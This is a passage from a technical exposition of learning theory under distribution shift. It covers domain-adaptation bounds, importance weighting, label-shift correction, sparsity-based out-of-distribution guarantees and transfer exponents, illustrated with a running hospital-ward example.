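Here J is the joint error, the smallest value of R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) that any single classifier h* in the class achieves. D measures the distance between the input distributions that classifiers in the class can detect. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q.

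The proof has three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves J.

1. When h mislabels a target patient, either h* mislabels that patient too or h and h* disagree. So R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of D, Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + D.
3. When h and h* disagree on a source patient, at least one of them is wrong. So P(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h*).

Adding the three gives the bound. The bound does not assume covariate shift, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that assuming it alongside these two conditions is redundant. Neither D nor J can be dropped from the bound. In ward B of the odd-even example, D is 0.0002 but J is 1, and in the example with the top 1 per cent, J is at most 0.02 but D is 0.99.

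The hospital can estimate R_P(h) from its labelled patients, and D from unlabelled readings alone. To estimate D, it looks for the region of disagreement between two classifiers that best separates target readings from source readings. If that region contains 70 per cent of the target readings and 40 per cent of the source readings, the estimate is 0.3. With m′ unlabelled readings from each distribution, the allowance for sampling error in the theorem is

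4 √( [ 2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ) ] / m′ )

For thresholds and δ = 0.05, this is 0.19 with 10,000 readings from each and 0.023 with a million. As with ERM, finding the exact optimum is usually intractable, so Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues approximate it with a convex loss. Mohri's *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms* describes a version of D for other losses, such as the hinge loss.

J depends on the target labels, so the hospital cannot estimate it from the data it has. Users of the bound usually assume that J is small, but this assumption becomes less safe when they try to reduce D. A popular method, domain-adversarial learning, trains a network to transform the inputs so that a second classifier cannot tell source from target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this can make D smaller while making J larger. The label-shift table shows why. If a transformation makes the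 source and target inputs identically distributed, any classifier that uses only the transformed inputs predicts 1 for the same share of patients in both groups. But 20 per cent of source patients and 40 per cent of target patients have label 1, so the classifier's source and target risks must add up to at least 0.2. The original classifier's risks add up to 0.38 without the transformation, so such a transformation might still help, but it cannot bring J below 0.2.

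Other bounds replace J with an explicit measure of concept shift, such as the average difference between the label probabilities under P and Q at the same input. Chen and Xia (2026) object in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this average has no definite value when the target includes inputs that never occur in the source. In the odd-even example, P does not determine the probability of label 1 at an even reading, so we could assign that probability any value.

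Chen and Xia compare labels at nearby inputs instead of identical ones. They pair source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance within pairs is small, and an added term makes the pairing unique. Covariate shift is this average distance, and concept shift is the average difference between the label distributions within pairs. If a model's output changes only gradually with its input, and the loss changes gradually with the output and the label, then the target loss is at most the source loss plus a multiple of each quantity. In ward B, pairing neighbouring readings gives a distance of 0.01, but the labels differ in every pair, so the measure correctly gives a large concept shift. Chen and Xia prove that both quantities can be estimated from samples, though estimating concept shift requires labelled target data.

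### Thresholds on two intervals

The distance D can be large even when learning from the source works very well. In an example from *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020), source inputs are uniform on [0, 2], target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the correct classifier for both is a threshold at 1/2, with no label noise.

A threshold t between 0 and 1 mislabels a share |t − 1/2| of target inputs and half that share of source inputs. A threshold above 1 mislabels half of the target inputs and at least a quarter of the source inputs. The target risk is therefore at most twice the source risk. The factor of 2 comes from the density ratio, since the target density is twice the source density on [0, 1].

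With n source examples, ERM chooses a threshold between the closest examples on either side of 1/2. Its source risk can exceed ε only if an interval of probability ε immediately to the left or right of 1/2 contains no examples, which happens with probability at most 2 exp(−εn). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the source risk is therefore at most 0.00037 and the target risk at most 0.00074. Both bounds shrink at rate 1/n, the same rate as with target data.

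At a threshold of 1, the target risk is 1/2 and the source risk is 1/4, so the Y-discrepancy is 1/4. A bound that adds this discrepancy to the source risk never falls below 0.25, for any n. The distance D is larger because it compares pairs of classifiers. Thresholds 0 and 1 disagree on all target inputs but only half of the source inputs, so D is 1/2. Even though J is zero, the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues stays above 0.5. Both bounds are correct, but they add the largest difference over the whole class. ERM will almost never choose a threshold near 1, and for thresholds near 1/2 the source and target risks are both close to zero.

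Chen and Xia's measure has a related weakness in this example. A quarter of the source inputs and half of the target inputs have label 1, so however source inputs are paired with target inputs, at least a quarter of the pairs have different labels. The measured concept shift is therefore at least 1/4, even though the labelling rule is the same in both distributions.

We could compute the discrepancy only over classifiers with low source risk, as in the localisation argument for fast rates. This works for the two intervals, but Hanneke and Kpotufe show that it can still give the wrong rate. If source inputs are concentrated near the correct threshold, n source inputs can locate the threshold to within order 1/n², which is better than target data would allow, but the localised discrepancy is still of order 1/n.

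D is also the same in both directions of transfer, even when one direction is much harder. Suppose the correct threshold is 3/2 instead, with D still equal to 1/2. A classifier trained on [0, 2] makes almost no errors on [0, 1]. But if the training inputs come from [0, 1], they all have the same label, so ERM may choose any threshold from 1 to 2 and have a risk of up to 1/4 on [0, 2]. Hanneke and Kpotufe replace such distances with transfer exponents, which directly relate the excess risks on the training and test distributions and can differ by direction.

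Shared inputs are not always necessary either. In another of their examples, source and target inputs are uniformly distributed on two spheres of different sizes with the same centre, and every classifier splits the space with a flat boundary through that centre. Each classifier's prediction depends only on direction from the centre, so its risk is the same on both spheres although they share no points. In the odd-even example, by contrast, nothing connects the target labels to the source labels.

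### A classifier that reads an irrelevant pixel

Sometimes the inputs change completely between training and test, but only in ways that should not matter. The preprint *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) starts with the example of training a classifier to distinguish cats from dogs on images that all happen to have a red top-left pixel. One classifier bases its answer only on the animal. A second gives the same answer as the first when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both classify every training image correctly, but if the pixel is yellow in every test image, the second is always wrong.

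If the class contains both classifiers, they agree on every training image and disagree on every test image, so D is 1 and the bound above is empty. Aaronson and colleagues instead limit the number of features a classifier may use. Suppose each input has m features, the correct rule f uses at most k of them, and the learner considers only classifiers that also use at most k. Let d_k be the VC dimension of the rules available once the k features are fixed. For some constant C, if

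n ≥ C · [ (d_k + k ln m) / ε ] · ln( 1/(δε) )

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every such classifier h with no training errors has a target risk of at most ε. The guarantee holds for every target distribution that gives the features used by h or f the same joint distribution as the source does. All other features may change in any way.

In the proof, the features can be chosen in at most m^k ways, so the VC dimension of the combined class is at most 4d_k + 10k ln m. The standard realisable bound then limits the source risk of h. Whether h and f disagree depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. Those features have the same joint distribution under source and target, so h and f disagree with the same probability under both.

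With k = 3, d_k = 4 and 1,000 features, the VC dimension is at most 223. Increasing the number of features to a million raises this limit to only about 430. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the realisable bound from the previous section is 0.05 for 1,000 features and 0.09 for a million.

The training and test distributions must match on the features h uses as well as those f uses. In the pixel example, f uses only the animal, and the second classifier can fail even if the distribution of animals stays the same. Matching each feature's distribution separately is also not enough. Suppose two oximeters always agree in the training data, and f uses the first while h uses the second. If the second oximeter's readings are assigned to the wrong patients in the new ward, their overall distribution stays the same, but h no longer predicts well.

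Checking the condition for a particular ward requires knowing which features f uses, although the learner does not need this information. If only the source data has labels, several sets of features may explain the data equally well. Limiting k helps by ruling out some of these sets. For example, if k = 1 and the animal counts as a single feature, the classifier that uses both the animal and the pixel is ruled out.

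Aaronson and colleagues relax the condition in two ways. The relevant features need not match exactly. It is enough that every event with target probability at least ε has a source probability of at least r times as much, at the cost of replacing ε by rε in the sample size. And if no classifier is perfect, ERM over the classifiers with at most k features satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ (L* + J)/r + ε

where L* is the lowest source risk in the class. The number of examples is then of order (d_k + k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(r²ε²), and the matching condition applies to the features of h and of the best joint classifier. If L* is 0.05 and J is 0.12, the target risk is at most 0.17 + ε for r = 1 and 0.34 + ε for r = 1/2. The joint error thus remains in the bound, while r replaces D.

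The theorem depends on how the features are defined. Aaronson and colleagues connect this dependence to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. All emeralds observed so far fit both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". If the features are the time and the type of stone, the green rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two, so setting k = 1 excludes grue. But if we replace the type of stone with a feature that records whether it is an emerald before that date or a sapphire after it, the grue rule uses one feature and the green rule uses two. The theorem therefore explains successful generalisation only if the given features are the right ones.

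To reduce this dependence, Aaronson and colleagues also consider rules that use k linear combinations of the features. Similar guarantees hold if the source and target match on the combinations that h and f use. However, the VC dimension may then grow in proportion to m instead of ln m. It is 1,001 for flat boundaries on 1,000 features, even though each boundary uses a single linear combination, and it is infinite for some other rules. Linear combinations also do not remove the difficulty with grue, because the redefined feature is not a linear function of the original ones.

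Their experiment uses US census data from 2024. They trained a logistic regression on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on Texans. After restricting both states to the 30 most common occupations in California, they had 81,451 people from California and 58,797 from Texas, described by 711 columns. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero, and a weaker penalty lets the model use more columns. The table shows some of their results, averaged over five random splits. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on each of the two labels.

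| Columns used | Balanced accuracy, held-out Californians | Balanced accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| 52 | 0.867 | 0.861 |
| 102 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| 449 | 0.877 | 0.862 |
| 672 | 0.877 | 0.829 |
| 702 | 0.876 | 0.773 |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at about 102 columns, roughly where the model starts to use columns whose distributions differ more between the states. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. They compared columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns the columns' joint distribution, and they do not know which features the best rule uses.

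Sparsity is probably not the whole explanation. More than half of the drop in Texas occurs as the number of columns rises only from 672 to 702. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Ignoring Texas when choosing the penalty loses little accuracy there. The setting with the highest accuracy on held-out Californians uses 449 columns and scores 0.862 in Texas, 0.006 below the peak.

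### Which shifts occur in real data

The choice between these theorems depends partly on which kind of shift is common. Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong studied this question for tabular data in *On the need for a language describing distribution shifts* (2023). According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), the most common kind depends on the type of data. In computer vision, changes in the inputs dominate, because people label the same image in much the same way wherever it comes from. In tabular data, concept shift is common, because tables often omit variables that affect the label. The paper gives this as background to its experiments, which test ways of adapting to 7,650 shifts between places in three US datasets on income, mobility and public health insurance. It also says that most research has addressed changes in the inputs, and that under concept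 shift the source data may contain little information about the target.

A missing variable can turn covariate shift into concept shift. Suppose a hospital does not record chronic lung disease, and that 70 per cent of patients with low readings need intensive care if they don't have the disease, but only 10 per cent if they do. If one in six patients with low readings has the disease, 60 per cent of the whole group need intensive care. If three in four have it, 25 per cent need intensive care, which gives the two percentages in the concept-shift table. If the hospital recorded the disease, the same change would be a covariate shift, and the label probabilities it had learned for patients with and without the disease would still be valid.

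With labels from the new ward, the hospital can measure how much each kind of change contributes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in average loss into a covariate part and an outcome part. The covariate part is the change that would occur if the inputs shifted but the expected loss at each input stayed the same, and the outcome part is the rest. In the label-shift table, the classifier originally errs on 40 per cent of low readings and 10 per cent of high readings. The ward has 300 low and 700 high readings per 1,000 patients, so the old error rates would give a risk of 0.19. The rise from 0.16 to 0.22 is therefore half covariate shift and half outcome shift.

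Such averages can hide changes in opposite directions. In the same table, the error rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent for patients with low readings and rises from 10 to about 23 per cent for those with high readings. The paper's method therefore first tests whether either part of the shift causes a large drop in performance in some subgroup, then searches for small sets of variables that explain the drop. Computing the split requires the source's expected loss at the target inputs, so the hospital cannot do it without a further assumption where the ward has readings that never occurred in the training data.

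## Reweighting the training data

Because covariate shift leaves a classifier's error rate at each reading unchanged, the hospital can estimate the risk in the new ward from its old patients, if it counts an error more heavily when that patient's reading is more common in the ward. This is importance weighting. The weight is the density ratio w(x), which is how many times more likely a reading x is under Q than under P, and the weighted training error is

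R̂_w(h) = (1/n) · (sum of w(x_i) over the training patients that h mislabels)

In the covariate-shift table, the number of patients with low readings rises from 200 per 1,000 in the source to 500 in the target, so they get a weight of 2.5. The number with high readings falls from 800 to 500, so they get a weight of 0.625. The classifier mislabels 80 source patients in each group, so the weighted count is 80 × 2.5 + 80 × 0.625 = 250 errors per 1,000 patients, which matches the target risk of 0.25.

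The general proof is a cancellation. Let e(x) be the probability that h mislabels a patient with reading x. On average over samples, R̂_w(h) equals

Σ P(x) w(x) e(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · e(x) = Σ Q(x) e(x) = R_Q(h)

with integrals in place of sums if readings are continuous. The cancellation requires e(x) to be the same under P and Q, which covariate shift guarantees, and P(x) to be positive wherever Q(x) is. Each patient's term then has the right average, so the step of Hoeffding's proof that failed under distribution shift works again.

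### What large weights cost

If w(x) never exceeds W, each weighted error lies between 0 and W, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of at most W √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). This is W times the usual gap, even if very few patients have a weight near W. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, use Bernstein's inequality to obtain a bound that depends mainly on S, the mean square of the weights under P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

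R_Q(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + √( 2S ln(1/δ) / n ) + 2W ln(1/δ) / (3n)

The variance of a single weighted error is at most S, and W now appears only in the term of order 1/n. For a finite class of M classifiers, ln(M/δ) replaces ln(1/δ).

Suppose 90 per cent of source patients are under 65 and 10 per cent are older, and these shares are reversed in the new ward. The weights are 1/9 for younger patients and 9 for older ones, so W = 9 and S = 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9², or about 8.1. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is 0.110 under the one-sided Hoeffding bound and 0.072 under the new bound. A more general version of the theorem also uses the risk, because a classifier that rarely makes errors makes few on heavily weighted patients. If the target risk is 0.05, the gap can be as small as 0.018.

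The ratio n/S is the effective sample size. It is only about 1,230 here because older patients make up nine tenths of the ward but only about 1,000 of the 10,000 source patients. Suppose the hospital has exactly 9,000 younger and 1,000 older patients, measures the error rate in each group, and weights each rate by that group's share of the ward. If the classifier errs equally often in both groups, this estimate has the same variance as an error rate measured on 1,233 patients from the ward.

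Cortes and colleagues also give a lower bound. If the class contains a classifier that misclassifies every example, and n is large enough, then with at least a fixed positive probability some classifier's weighted error differs from its target risk by at least √((S − 1)/(4n)). The always-wrong classifier has a risk of 1, but its weighted error is the average weight in the sample, which varies from sample to sample. Dividing each weight by the total removes this variation but introduces a small bias. When S is finite, the normalized and original weights are close with high probability.

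W is infinite for many ordinary distributions. For example, if readings follow a bell curve in both places, with the same spread but means t standard deviations apart, the ratio has no upper limit and S is exp(t²). With 10,000 patients, the effective sample size is about 3,700 for t = 1, 183 for t = 2, and close to 1 for t = 3. When the hospital records several independent measurements, S is the product of their individual values. If there are twenty and each shifts by only half a standard deviation, S is about 148, and the effective sample size for 10,000 patients is about 67.

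When W is infinite but S is finite, Cortes and colleagues prove a guarantee that shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). For thresholds with S = 8.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is 0.60 at 10,000 patients and 0.12 at a million. For bell curves, S is also infinite when the source's standard deviation is at most 0.71 times the target's. They tested both finite and infinite S on artificial data with two inputs, over 40 runs. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, weighted ERM learned fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error stayed close to 50 per cent even with 5,000 examples, because a few extreme examples received almost all the weight.

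### Clipping, estimated weights and unseen inputs

A common remedy is to clip the weights, reducing any weight above a chosen limit to that limit. Suppose a rare condition affects 0.1 per cent of source patients and 5 per cent of the ward. Each of these patients has a weight of 50, and together they add 2.5 to S. Clipping at 10 reduces this contribution to 0.1, but it can also make the weighted error underestimate the target risk by up to 0.001 × 40 = 0.04, however large n is. In the experiment with the ratio of 0.75, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1 per cent of the weights, and then it made the results worse. Cortes and colleagues got better results by grouping weights of similar size and replacing each weight with its group's average. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation.

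The guarantees for reweighting assume that the learner knows the weights w, but the hospital has to estimate them from unlabelled patients. Using an estimate ŵ instead of w changes the expected weighted error by at most the average of |ŵ − w| under P. If the hospital thinks that 85 per cent of the ward's patients are older, when in fact 90 per cent are, its estimate of the error is off by 0.05 times the difference between the two groups' error rates, and more labelled source patients will not correct this. With two groups, 10,000 unlabelled patients from the ward are enough to estimate the share of older patients to within 0.014. With many continuous measurements, the hospital needs the ratio at every combination of values, which is much harder to estimate. Clipping is more likely to help then, since some of the largest weights may be estimation errors.

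Weighting cannot correct for inputs that the source never produces. Suppose 5 per cent of the ward's patients are children and the source has none. The weighted error then estimates only the part of the risk that comes from adults, and the true risk may be up to 0.05 higher. If one source patient in a million is a child, the weights exist and the estimate is unbiased, but about 99 per cent of samples of 10,000 still contain no child. In the remaining samples, each child the classifier mislabels adds 5 to the estimated risk.

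### When the weights are unnecessary

If the class contains the Bayes classifier, a classifier with source excess risk E has target excess risk at most W·E. The bound holds because no reading is more than W times as common in the ward as in the source, and covariate shift does not change |2η(x) − 1|, the increase in error probability from predicting the less likely label at reading x. Ordinary ERM on the source therefore also approaches the lowest possible risk on the target, at the same rate. The factor of 2 for thresholds on two intervals was one such W.

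Weighting can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose younger and older patients are equally likely to need intensive care, and the hospital wants to estimate that probability. The plain and weighted averages over 10,000 source patients are both unbiased for the ward, but with the weights of 1/9 and 9, the weighted average has more than eight times the variance.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, turn this into a general result for parametric models, including logistic regression. They compare unweighted maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the source labels most probable, with every other method that uses labelled source data. They measure excess risk with the log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the label that occurs. If the model is correct and n is large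 enough, maximum likelihood has a target excess risk of at most a constant times

T ln(k/δ) / n

where k is the number of parameters. T is the trace of I_Q · I_P⁻¹, a product of two Fisher information matrices. I_P measures how precisely source data determine the parameters, and I_Q how much an error in them costs on the target. Without any shift, T equals k. Ge and colleagues also prove that for every method there are parameter values at which the expected excess risk is at least T/(50n). Shimodaira had shown in 2000 that the unweighted estimator is the best of the weighted ones when the model is correct, but only as n goes to infinity.

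The theorem does not require a density ratio. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, source inputs lie on a sphere and target inputs lie on the same sphere shifted by a distance r, so the two have almost no points in common. A correct logistic model still extrapolates from one sphere to the other, and T is of order k + r². However, the required sample size is of order k⁴(1 + r⁶), up to a logarithmic factor, which is several million for k = 10 and r = 3. Ge and colleagues say this threshold may not be tight. They argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correct, but a threshold of this kind excludes models with more parameters than training examples.

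If the class does not contain the right rule, weighting changes which classifier is best. In the earlier example with the cut-off at 95, a threshold of 90 errs on readings above 95 and a threshold of 100 on those from 90 to 95. Suppose the readings now have these shares:

| Readings | Share of source | Share of target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90 to 95 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
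| Above 95 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |

With enough source patients, unweighted ERM almost always chooses 90, which has a risk of 0.2 on the source and 0.3 on the target. Weighted ERM chooses 100, which has a target risk of 0.2. S is 1.08, so the correction has almost no downside here. Ge and colleagues prove a bound for weighted maximum likelihood with incorrect models, provided the density ratio is bounded, and construct a case in which no method does better by more than a constant factor. The second result is weaker than their theorem for correct models, which covers a wide range of models and distributions.

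Flexible methods that make few assumptions about η may not need weights either. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) cites a proof by Kpotufe and Martinet that an unweighted nearest-neighbour classifier reaches the minimax rate under covariate shift.

Several of the more detailed minimax results concern regression with squared error rather than classification. Ge and colleagues describe one by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright on kernel ridge regression, a regression counterpart of the SVM. If the density ratio is bounded, the unweighted method is optimal with the right penalty. If the ratio is unbounded but S is finite, a version with clipped weights is optimal. A preprint by Zamolodtchikov (2026), *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, uses the average of p(x)^(−γ) over target inputs, where p is the source density.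 This average becomes infinite once γ exceeds a threshold γ*. For a regression function with smoothness s ≤ 1 and k inputs, the squared error shrinks roughly like n^(−γ*) or n^(−2s/(2s + k)), whichever is slower. The theory allows unbounded inputs, but not Gaussian ones.

*Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (Wang, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025, preprint) studies regression when the target inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional surface within the range of the source inputs, so no density ratio exists. If the surface has two dimensions, the source inputs have ten, and the regression function has smoothness s = 1, a million source examples help about as much as 100 target examples, ignoring constants.

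A plug-in rule's excess risk over the Bayes classifier is at most twice the root mean squared error of its estimate of η. Upper bounds for regression can therefore sometimes carry over to classification, but claims of optimality do not. Zamolodtchikov's model also assumes that the noise is independent of the input, which is generally false when the labels are 0 and 1.

### Recovering the new label frequencies

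Under label shift, the weight is Q(y)/P(y), which depends on the label instead of the input, so with two labels the hospital needs only two weights. It has no labels from the ward, but it can use a classifier's predictions there. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) relies on the fact that a fixed classifier's predictions depend only on the inputs. If the distribution of inputs given each label has not changed, neither has the probability of each prediction given each label.

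In the label-shift table, the classifier predicts 1 for 60 per cent of patients with label 1 and 10 per cent of those with label 0. In the ward it predicts 1 for 300 of 1,000 patients. If a share q of the ward has label 1, then 0.30 = 0.60q + 0.10(1 − q), which gives

q = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.40

The correct share of label 1 in the target is therefore 40 per cent, although the classifier predicts 1 for only 30 per cent of target examples. In the source, 20 per cent of examples have label 1, so the weights are 0.40/0.20 = 2 for label 1 and 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for label 0. The classifier makes 80 errors on each label per 1,000 source examples. Weighting these errors gives 2 × 80 + 0.75 × 80 = 220 per 1,000, which matches the target risk of 0.22. With more than two labels, the same argument gives a system of linear equations whose coefficients are the entries of the confusion matrix,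 which records how often each prediction occurs together with each label on the source.

Besides label shift, the method requires that every label in the target occur in the source and that the confusion matrix be invertible. With two labels, the matrix is invertible if the classifier predicts 1 at different rates for the two labels. A biased or inaccurate classifier can meet this condition, and the hospital can check it on source data.

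The hospital cannot check label shift the same way. If it applies the formula to the covariate-shift table, where half the ward's readings are low, it gets q = 0.80, while the true share is 0.35. The hospital cannot detect this error from the unlabelled readings, because label shift could produce any share of low readings from 10 to 60 per cent, including the 50 per cent observed.

Sampling error in the share of predictions grows when the formula divides by the difference between the two rates. With 10,000 unlabelled patients, a gap of 0.014 becomes 0.027 in q. If the classifier predicted 1 for 15 and 10 per cent of the two groups, the gap would be 0.27. For L labels and m unlabelled target inputs, Lipton and colleagues bound the squared distance between the estimated and true weights by a constant times

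(1/σ²) · [ ‖w‖² (ln n)/n + L (ln m)/m ]

where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. The theorem requires n to exceed 80 (ln n)/σ². In the example σ is about 0.11, so the theorem applies only from about 75,000 source patients.

In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019), Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues proved a bound for a classifier trained with such weights. To their knowledge, it was the first that required no target labels. They also regularised the weight estimates, which are unreliable when samples are small. *Importance Weight Estimation and Generalization in Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2020) multiplies the estimated difference between each weight and 1 by a factor γ. With γ = 0.5, the weights of 2 and 0.75 become 1.5 and 0.875, and γ = 0 gives ordinary ERM.

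Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, show that Lipton and colleagues' approach has the best possible rate for classification with a smooth density for each label. The excess risk over the Bayes classifier is of order

[ n^(−2s/(2s+k)) + 1/m ]^((1+α)/2)

where α is the margin exponent on the target and s ≤ 1 is the smoothness. With k = 2, s = 1 and 10,000 source patients, the first term is 0.01, so beyond a few hundred unlabelled patients from the ward, more of them hardly improve the rate. The result assumes that neither label is very rare in either place, that both labels can occur at the same inputs, and that the target's input density lies between two positive constants wherever it is not zero.

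### Class imbalance as a transfer problem

Many practitioners change the label frequencies on purpose. Suppose 10 per cent of patients need intensive care, and a measurement follows a bell curve for each label, with means two standard deviations apart. The Bayes classifier then misses 54 per cent of the patients who need intensive care, because predicting that a patient doesn't need it is usually right. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, a January 2026 preprint by Xia and Klusowski, treats rebalancing as label shift, with the imbalanced data as the source and a hypothetical distribution in which both labels are equally common as the target. The best rule for the balanced target misses only 16 per cent, but its risk in the hospital's actual population is 0.159, compared with 0.070 for the Bayes classifier. Balancing therefore makes sense only if missed cases matter more than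 false alarms.

A common way to balance the data is to add artificial examples of the rare label until both labels are equally frequent. Xia and Klusowski bound the resulting excess loss on the balanced target by the sum of two main parts. The first is the rate the learner would achieve with real balanced data. The second depends on how much the artificial examples differ from real ones. If a generative model produces them, the second part is at most 4b times the total-variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one, where b is the largest possible loss. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event.

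If the hospital copies randomly chosen patients with the rare label, that distance is 1 for continuous measurements and the bound gives no guarantee. A separate proof shows that copying is no worse, up to constants and logarithmic factors, than training on 2N₁ balanced examples, where N₁ is the number of real examples with the rare label. Here 2N₁ is 2,000, because 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have the rare label. Weighting the rare label by 5 and the common label by 0.56 instead gives an effective sample size of 3,600, which is of the same order. Discarding patients with the common label has a similar guarantee to copying.

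SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates new examples on the line between a rare-label example and one of its nearest neighbours with the same label. Its bound has an extra term of order N₁^(−1/k) for k inputs. Ignoring constants, this term is 0.03 for two inputs and 0.50 for ten. In Xia and Klusowski's simulations with logistic regression, SMOTE had a larger excess loss than copying almost every time, and the gap grew with the number of inputs. The bound alone cannot show that SMOTE is worse, because it is only an upper bound.

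The hospital can also leave the data unchanged, estimate η on the source, and convert the estimate to the balanced target. This is equivalent to predicting 1 when the estimated probability is at least 0.1, the overall share of the rare label, instead of at least 1/2. The conversion can multiply the estimate's root mean squared error by up to 6.7 when the rare label makes up 10 per cent of the data, and by up to 70 when it makes up 1 per cent. Xia and Klusowski conclude that rebalancing is more accurate and conversion is simpler, but they compare only upper bounds. Their guarantees for artificial examples also assume that the class contains the true label probabilities for the balanced target. Without that assumption, training on balanced and on unbalanced data can produce different classifiers even with unlimited data, as in the threshold example above.

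## Combining source data with labelled target data

Suppose the hospital also follows up some patients in the new ward, and so has n_P labelled patients from P and n_Q from Q. Target labels usually cost more, so n_Q is much smaller than n_P. How much these extra labels help depends on how reliably a classifier with low source risk also has low target risk.

### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe describe this tie with a single number. Let E_P(h) and E_Q(h) be the excess risks of h on the source and on the target, each measured against the best classifier in the class. Then ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C, every classifier h in the class satisfies

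E_Q(h)^ρ ≤ C · E_P(h)

The smallest such ρ gives the strongest guarantee. In the example with thresholds on two intervals, ρ = 1 and C = 2. If ρ = 2 and C = 1, an excess error of 0.0001 on the source can mean an excess error of 0.01 on the target.

Hanneke and Kpotufe get larger exponents when the source density thins out near the correct threshold. Suppose the ward's readings are spread evenly from 80 to 100, the correct threshold is 90 and the labels contain no noise. The source hospital refers most borderline patients elsewhere, so the density of its readings is proportional to their distance from 90. A threshold of 91 mislabels 5 per cent of the ward's patients but only 0.5 per cent of source patients. A threshold of 90.1 mislabels 0.5 per cent of the ward's patients and 0.005 per cent of source patients. Dividing the source risk by 100 therefore divides the target risk by only 10, so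 ρ = 2. With 10,000 source patients and δ = 0.05, the bound on ERM's source risk is 0.00037, the same as for the two intervals, but the bound on its target risk rises from 0.00074 to 0.014. Density-ratio weights would not help, because their mean square S is infinite here.

In the other direction, the same pair of distributions has an exponent of 1/2. A threshold learned from n_Q patients in the ward is typically within order 1/n_Q of 90, and so mislabels only about 1/n_Q² of source patients. The ward's data are then more useful for the source hospital than its own. (If the source density thins out on only one side of the threshold, as in Hanneke and Kpotufe's version, this exponent is 1.)

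A finite ρ requires the best classifier for the source to be best for the target too, but the label probabilities may differ between the two.

### The better of two samples

Let β_P and β_Q be the exponents in the Bernstein condition for the two distributions. Up to constants and logarithms, Hanneke and Kpotufe's best guarantee on the target excess risk is the smaller of a source term and a target term:

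min { (d/n_P)^(1/((2−β_P)ρ)), (d/n_Q)^(1/(2−β_Q)) }

The source term is the usual rate for learning from n_P source examples, raised to the power 1/ρ. The table gives its value, ignoring constants, for d = 10 and a million source examples.

| ρ | Source term, β_P = 1 | Source term, β_P = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.15 |

With 1,000 target examples, the target term is 0.01 if β_Q = 1 and 0.1 if β_Q = 0. If neither distribution has label noise, a million source examples are as useful as about 3,200 target examples when ρ = 2 and about 460 when ρ = 3. Label noise in the source can also make the million source examples less useful than the 1,000 target examples. With β_P = 0, β_Q = 1 and ρ = 2, the source term is 0.056 and the target term is 0.01.

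Because the rate is a minimum, ERM on one of the two samples alone achieves it. Combining the samples improves the guarantee by at most a constant or logarithmic factor for any learner, proper or improper, when ρ ≥ 1, d ≥ 9 and both Bernstein exponents are below 1. To prove this, Hanneke and Kpotufe place all inputs on d points and construct many pairs of distributions that differ only in their labels. Even with both samples, no learner can reliably tell these pairs apart, although their best classifiers differ substantially on the target. The lower bound does not cover an exponent of exactly 1, so the figures without noise illustrate only what is achievable.

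The hospital may also be able to choose which labels to buy. If it wants a target excess risk of 0.01 with d = 10 and no noise, it needs about 1,000 target labels or, for ρ = 2, about 100,000 source labels. Buying source labels is cheaper only if each costs less than a hundredth as much as a target label. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that does not require knowing ρ. It spends equal amounts on both kinds of label and keeps doubling them until one of the samples leaves only classifiers that nearly agree on the target inputs. If the two distributions share a best classifier, the procedure's total cost is within constant and logarithmic factors of the cheaper option's.

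### Why hold-out selection can lose the fast rate

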